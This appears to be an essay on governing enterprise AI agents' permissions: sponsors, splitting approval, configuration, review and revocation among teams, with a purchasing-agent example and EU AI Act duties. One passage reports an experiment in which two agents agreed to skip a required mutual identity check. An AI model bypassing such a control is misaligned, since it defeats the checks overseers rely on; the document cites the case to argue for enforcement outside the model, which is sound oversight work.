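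Sponsors also have limited time. If the head of procurement from the earlier example spends half an hour every quarter reviewing each of 45 inherited agents, that comes to 90 hours a year. Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents and has given up on reviewing them all by hand. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft uses automated rules to pick out the agents whose permissions, connections or usage deserve attention. Sponsors elsewhere would need similar help, which the sponsor field doesn't provide.

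Naming a group as sponsor solves some of these problems, because the group survives any one departure and somebody in it may be at work when others are on holiday. But every member has the sponsor's full powers. If the whole procurement department sponsors the purchasing agent, any of its 20 staff can disable or delete it, and each may assume that a colleague has read the expiry notice. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent, including up to five groups, which is a high limit for a role meant to make someone accountable.

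Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that when a group's membership updates automatically, a new member's sponsor rights can take up to 24 hours after a change to work. Naming one person, with a small group as backup, would be sensible. I expect this to work better than either alone, but no study compares them.

### Whether a named contact speeds things up

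The best reason to record a sponsor's name is so the security team knows whom to call when an agent misbehaves. Somebody has to find out quickly whether the behaviour is expected and what will break if the agent stops. Entra's report on risky agents shows each agent's sponsors next to its risk level. The analyst who found an old service account and left it alone had no one to ask. A sponsor doesn't have to be a good reviewer to help, and even one who knows little about the agent may know which colleague does.

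An administrator can disable an agent in Entra without the sponsor's help, and should do so in an obvious emergency. A sponsor helps most in doubtful cases, where the security team would otherwise hesitate to disable the agent for fear of stopping supplier payments. If the sponsor has left or doesn't answer, the team may lose time waiting for a reply and could end up acting later than if no sponsor had been listed.

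The survey for Strata is the closest thing to evidence on this, but it is limited. It found that 28% of organisations, about 80 of the 285 respondents, could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all environments. The share that can trace actions to a human sponsor may be smaller, because the 28% also counts tracing to a system.

Since 28% could trace actions and only 21% had a real-time registry, at least 7% could trace them without one. The figures don't show whether a registry helped the others. The two groups total 49%, so they might not overlap at all, although that seems unlikely. The survey predates the release of Agent 365 and didn't measure how long anyone took to revoke access.

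Tracing an action is a separate task from finding the agent's sponsor. In its advice on the survey, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that every meaningful action be traceable to the agent's identity, the person or system that started it, and the authorisation and environment at the time. If a clerk asks the purchasing agent for an order, the log should identify the clerk, and the registry should identify the head of procurement as the agent's sponsor. If agents share service accounts, the company cannot tell which one placed the order, even with perfect sponsor records.

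Microsoft's administrators used Agent 365 to analyse, within minutes, the activity and locations of 58,000 people using one popular agent, so a central registry can speed up finding information. But Microsoft says it is still working out how to run the system, and its staff still have to check the registry for errors. Garima Tiwari, a product manager there, had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but the hardest part was getting the IT, security, identity, product and business teams to meet every week, look at the same information and act on it together.

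A company could measure the benefit of sponsorship with a drill: message the sponsors of 50 randomly chosen agents and ask what each agent does, what it can reach and what would happen if it stopped that afternoon. The share who answer correctly within an hour would be a better measure of the company's readiness than the share of agents with a sponsor on record, which in Entra should be close to 100% from the day the agents are created.

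## Dividing responsibility among the teams

A sponsor who passes that drill knows what the agent does and what it can reach, but may have no power to change either. Someone has to decide which team holds each power over the agent's access. Five teams could reasonably lead: security, IAM, platform engineering, the AI team and the business unit that uses the agent.

### Responsibility only where there is control

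*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends choosing among the teams by making people responsible only for what they can control. Control requires the authority to act, access to the relevant information, tools that carry out the decision, and enough time to use them. An engineer might have permission to cancel a deployment but be unable to see the logs that show why it should be cancelled. A rollback command can't reverse a payment the agent has already made to a supplier.

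Jarmak takes the principle from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control an outcome. After an incident, companies often blame whoever approved the action, monitored the system or happened to be on call, even if that person couldn't have stopped it. A company that finds someone responsible for an outcome they can't control can give that person the missing ability or authority, or move the responsibility to someone who has both.

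Companies can test in advance whether the person responsible for an agent can stop it. They could ask the head of procurement to use their own account to stop the purchasing agent, since an administrator stopping it wouldn't show that the head of procurement can. Jarmak also suggests asking operators, reviewers and users separately who could stop the agent, and treating conflicting answers as a warning.

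Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for the rule is thin. It consists of the 2023 paper, which is conceptual, and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. The rule also lets a department avoid responsibility by never learning what its agent can do. The company should require such a department to learn this rather than excuse it.

### Security and IAM

A security team can notice dangers that the owner of a single system would miss. For example, an agent that can both read contracts and email suppliers could send one supplier's prices to another, but the owner of the contract repository and the email administrator may each see no harm in the agent's access to their own system. Security teams also have monitoring tools and, at larger companies, people on call at night.

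The best official support for having the security team lead comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. They advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT.

That advice concerns methods, and a company could follow it with a business unit in charge. The main objection to putting security in charge is that it doesn't know whether the purchasing agent needs to read contracts, and would have to find out for every agent in the company. Security could avoid this by only banning dangerous combinations of rights, but others would then make most of the everyday decisions. Under Jarmak's rule, security is well suited to stopping an agent in an emergency but not to deciding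 what the agent needs.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue for building on IAM in *Who Governs the Machine?*. Companies have spent three decades working out what their employees can access and who is responsible for that access, and in their view the failure is that companies haven't extended this discipline to software. The IAM team can usually list an agent's entitlements across many systems and set them to expire, which few other teams can do.

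But the IAM team seldom knows why an agent has a permission, and an analyst may be too junior to refuse a senior executive. The team's best reply is that it only needs the power to demand a reason from someone who knows it, and to let the permission lapse if no answer comes. Kurtz and Krawiecka divide the work in much this way. They propose that companies find a human owner for each AI identity through business unit leaders and application owners, and cover more than 90% of active identities within six months. They acknowledge that no study has followed companies through the plan.

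### Platform engineering and the AI team

If a spending limit appears only in an agent's instructions, it works only when the model follows them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers attributed this to the model treating the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such rules, which is a good argument for putting the team that runs that software in charge of them.

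As a working example, Jarmak describes a company data service that agents can use. The service is read-only, handles each request with the rights of the person who made it, and logs that person's name. An agent that uses it can't quietly build up more rights than its user has. The drawback is that some requests fail because the user lacks a permission that a shared service account would have had.

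Platform engineering has the tools and authority to configure access for agents on the company's platform, but it lacks the information to justify the limits it sets. An engineer who caps orders at $500, for example, is making purchasing policy, probably without knowing what a normal order costs. This is easy to solve, because procurement can choose the figure and platform engineering can enforce it. Agents that run outside the platform, such as one in an employee's browser, are harder to deal with, because platform engineers may be unable to limit them at all.

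The AI team built the agent, so it should be the first to know when the model, instructions or tools change. It can probably also tell a fault from an attack more quickly than other teams. Some companies in Okta's survey already leave agents to the team that deployed them.

Companies tend to judge an AI team by whether its agent works, and an agent with more rights fails less often. A team that approved its own agent's access could make its work look better by granting more rights. The team also can't fully predict what its agent will do, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions.

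The AI team could fairly answer that an outside approver will depend on the team's description of the agent anyway. That dependence is a reason to make the team write the description, including everything each tool can do, before the approver decides. The AI team would then be responsible for a false or incomplete description, which fits Jarmak's rule because the team controls what it writes.

### The business unit

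Procurement knows what the purchasing agent is for, and it also benefits from it. If security had to answer for the agent's mistakes while procurement kept the savings, procurement would have little reason to ask for less access. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether agents are ready to deploy, has companies assign a business owner within the first 30 days, before they start building tests.

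The same incentive makes procurement a poor judge of its own requests, because a purchasing department will usually prefer an agent that can do more. The department also can't understand most permission lists or change the settings, and business owners in the Aembit survey already seemed to have a larger share of the blame than of the control.

It seems better to give procurement more control over the agent than to move the blame to the technical teams, who wouldn't know what the agent was for. Procurement would be able to disable the agent, set its spending limit, and consult a plain-language list of its permissions. Procurement shouldn't be able to approve its own requests.

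An invented example from Sure shows how that separation could work. A finance agent receives a request to pay a registered supplier $75,000. The requester is allowed to create payment requests, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent has the supplier's bank details and a record of an earlier payment, and it can prepare the new one, but it should hold the payment until the approver agrees. Evaluators then repeat the request with the approval in place to check that the payment goes through. Sure gives the controlled agent much better scores than an uncontrolled one, but the scores illustrate the method and aren't test results.

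The best person to approve the purchasing agent's access may be someone outside the five teams, the owner of the finance system. The owner understands the risk of each right on that system and gains little if the agent succeeds, and is therefore more independent than procurement or the AI team. But the owner also loses nothing by refusing, so the company should set a deadline for decisions and let the sponsor appeal to a more senior manager.

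### Pressure to say yes

Having a team approve AI agents' permissions does little good if the team can't refuse them. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity*, reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls to make way for AI. The figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers who were using or piloting AI. Delinea sells software for controlling what people, machines and AI agents can access, so it benefits if companies think their controls are under threat.

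"Pressure" could mean anything from a manager asking for a quicker answer to an executive ordering a team to skip a check. Some of it may be justified, since a control that delays read-only access by three weeks probably should be looser. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how often security teams gave in.

In the same survey, two in three organisations said they don't consistently enforce controls that conflict with business speed, SecurityBrief UK reports. If everyone answered both questions, at least 57% reported both pressure and inconsistent enforcement, and at least 23% reported only pressure. Some security teams therefore seem to withstand the pressure.

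The respondents' opinions of their own companies deserve some caution. In the survey, 87% said their identity security was ready to support AI-driven automation, but 46% said their identity governance around AI systems was deficient, so at least 33% must have said both.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much access companies grant under pressure, but it gives a reason to keep the approver independent of the requester. If the head of procurement sets the approver's budget or bonus, requiring a second person's approval achieves little. Security teams can have the opposite bias. They are blamed for breaches but get little credit for useful agents, so they may refuse too many requests, and employees may then set up agents without asking.

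Companies can expose pressure to bypass checks by recording exceptions. Jarmak recommends that anyone who bypasses a check in an emergency record who is responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and what has to happen next. A company could require the same record from an executive who wants the purchasing agent to approve payments by Friday against the advice of the finance system's owner. The executive could overrule the owner, but would have to sign for the exception and set an end date. If the agent then paid the wrong supplier, the executive would be accountable for the decision to let it approve payments.

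### What governments and researchers ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in written policies. They say the people who design or operate an agent should decide when it needs human approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. They leave each organisation to choose which team is responsible.

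The agencies also recommend separation of duties, but between agents rather than people. One agent might coordinate the work, another read data and a third take actions. This could stop a single agent from both choosing a supplier and paying it, but it wouldn't stop one manager from both requesting and approving access for all three. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most advice and would presumably rule out a purchasing agent that approves payments.

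The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule, but only for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

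These requirements resemble Jarmak's four conditions, although Article 26 doesn't mention time. The article leaves companies free to organise their own resources, so it doesn't settle whether security or procurement should lead. Simply naming someone is unlikely to satisfy it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often assume pointing to an organisational chart is enough.

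An amending law signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that provide them. Older guidance, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's plan, still gives August 2026 as the start date. For most systems already in use on the relevant date, the duties will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards.

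*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment agents as high-risk, but finance agents that process invoices only if they assess creditworthiness. An agent that reorders printer paper is probably not high-risk. A company with both high-risk and other agents might reasonably divide responsibility the same way for all of them, following the stricter rules.

The taxonomy proposed by the researchers Kurtz and Krawiecka has no legal force, but it covers more agents than Article 26. They call for every AI identity, whatever its risk, to have a human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. They also call for a set procedure after an incident to identify the agent, reconstruct what it did, find which controls failed and decide who is accountable. Having a single owner for each identity doesn't settle who should approve the agent's access and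 who should review it.

### A division for the purchasing agent

The table below shows how a fairly large company could divide the six powers, though the design is untested. The agent in this example needs to read stock levels, read contracts and submit orders of up to $500 each. The head of procurement is its sponsor, and the legal department runs the contract repository.

| Power | Accountable role | What the role does | What it needs from others |
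|---|---|---|---|
| Justify | Sponsor (head of procurement) | States the task, the rights it needs, the order limit and an end date | The AI team's written list of what each tool can do |
| Approve | Resource owner (the owner of the finance, contract or stock system) | Accepts, narrows or refuses each right on that system | Security's advice on dangerous combinations |
| Configure | Technical owner (a platform engineering lead) | Sets the approved rights and limits in software outside the model | An identity from IAM and a working agent from the AI team |
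| Review | IAM lead | Lets each right lapse unless the sponsor confirms the need and the resource owner accepts the risk | Both answers, by a deadline |
| Revoke | Security duty manager | Disables the agent in an emergency and checks that lapsed rights are really gone | The sponsor's note on what will stop if the agent stops |
| Answer for misuse | Sponsor (head of procurement) | Explains what happened to management, auditors and suppliers, and covers losses from the department's budget | Logs and an account from each of the other roles |

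Three resource owners approve the agent's access, but each right has only one approver. The sponsor requests access and never approves it, so if the head of procurement also owned one of the systems, the finance director would approve rights on that system. Platform engineering can't add a right without the resource owner's recorded approval. IAM runs the review so that the engineers don't check their own settings.

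The last row could easily make the sponsor responsible for something the sponsor doesn't control. Inside the company, each role answers for how it used its own power. If the head of procurement asked for a $500 limit and an engineer entered $50,000 by mistake, the head of procurement would still have to explain the resulting order to the supplier, but the technical owner should answer to management for the wrong limit.

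The sponsor comes closest to being a lead owner in this arrangement, which suits an agent that works for one department. A company-wide assistant has no obvious business unit, so an executive might have to sponsor it. If platform engineering uses an agent to maintain servers, that team is also the business unit, so someone outside it should approve the agent's access.

Splitting the powers also takes time. Suppose a company has 2,000 agents, each agent needs two new rights a year, and each request takes ten minutes from each of three people. That comes to 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job, not counting time spent waiting for each other. The company could save much of that time by approving templates instead of individual agents, or by letting resource owners pre-approve common low-risk rights, such as reading stock levels.

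### Four events that test the table

If the head of procurement resigns, the agent has no sponsor to justify its rights or answer for its mistakes. The personnel system notifies IAM, and the finance director becomes temporary sponsor for 30 days, during which the agent keeps its rights but can't get new ones. If nobody has agreed to be the permanent sponsor by then, the agent loses its right to submit orders.

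This arrangement works only if IAM has the authority to let a useful agent stop. It can also break the separation of duties without anyone noticing. If the finance director owns the finance system, the director could now request access to it and approve the request. The company would need a rule that sends those requests to someone else for approval, and software that checks for the conflict whenever someone new takes over a role.

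*A tool is added.* The AI team wants to give an agent a tool that looks up suppliers' delivery times. The tool's description shows that it logs in to the finance system with an account that can also change suppliers' bank details. The head of procurement confirms that the agent needs delivery times, and the finance system's owner approves permission only to read them. Platform engineering then gives the tool an account with only that access.

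The division of responsibility in the table would have failed if the AI team had connected the tool without telling anyone, because IAM would have had nothing new to review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Platform engineering would have to enforce that list by blocking anything that isn't on it.

When the AI team switches the agent to a newer model, its permissions stay the same, so nothing in the table requires anyone to act. But the approvals were based partly on how the old model behaved, and the new one may use the same permissions differently, for example by trying more suppliers when the usual one runs out of paper.

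The company therefore also needs a rule that a new model triggers a review of the agent's riskier rights. The AI team would test the new model and report any differences, and for the first few weeks a person in procurement would approve each order. The agencies similarly advise increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and keeping the ability to revert to an earlier version. If the model's provider can replace it without notice, even the AI team may not know it has changed. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest linking each agent's identity to its model version, which would help IAM notice a change that nobody reported. The review rule gives the AI team a duty it can fulfil, although the table doesn't make that team accountable for any of the six powers.

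*The agent misbehaves at night.* At two in the morning, the agent starts placing a $400 order for paper every minute, each below the $500 limit. By eight o'clock it would have placed 360 orders worth $144,000. The head of procurement is asleep and has no time to act, so under Jarmak's rule can't be responsible for stopping the agent.

An alert goes to the security duty manager, who reads the sponsor's note and learns that the office can manage without the agent for several days. The duty manager disables the agent at twenty past two, after it has placed about 20 orders worth $8,000. The manager also cancels any tokens the agent holds for employees' delegated access. In the morning, procurement tries to cancel the orders while the AI team looks for the cause. The head of procurement asks for the agent to be switched back on, and the technical owner re-enables it only after security agrees.

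The duty manager did well, but the limit was badly chosen. A cap of $2,000 a day would have stopped the agent after five orders without anyone having to intervene. The head of procurement should answer for not asking for one, and the finance system's owner for approving the permission without it. The company also needs to promise the duty manager that they won't be punished for stopping an agent in good faith, even if the orders turn out to be genuine, because otherwise they may wait until morning to protect their career.

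### Smaller companies

A firm with 20 employees has no platform engineering team and nobody on call. One IT administrator or an outside provider could configure the agent, run the reviews and revoke access. The office manager could be the sponsor, and the bookkeeper could approve access to the accounts. Different people should hold these two roles, because separating requests from approvals takes a small firm very little effort. Someone other than the IT administrator should read through the agent's rights once or twice a year, since the administrator would otherwise be reviewing their own work.

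A firm without a security duty manager can use fixed limits instead. It could set the agent to run only during office hours, or have its bank require a second person to approve payments. In a one-person business, nobody else can approve anything, so the owner could let the agent prepare orders but submit them personally, or give the agent a prepaid card holding only what the business can afford to lose.
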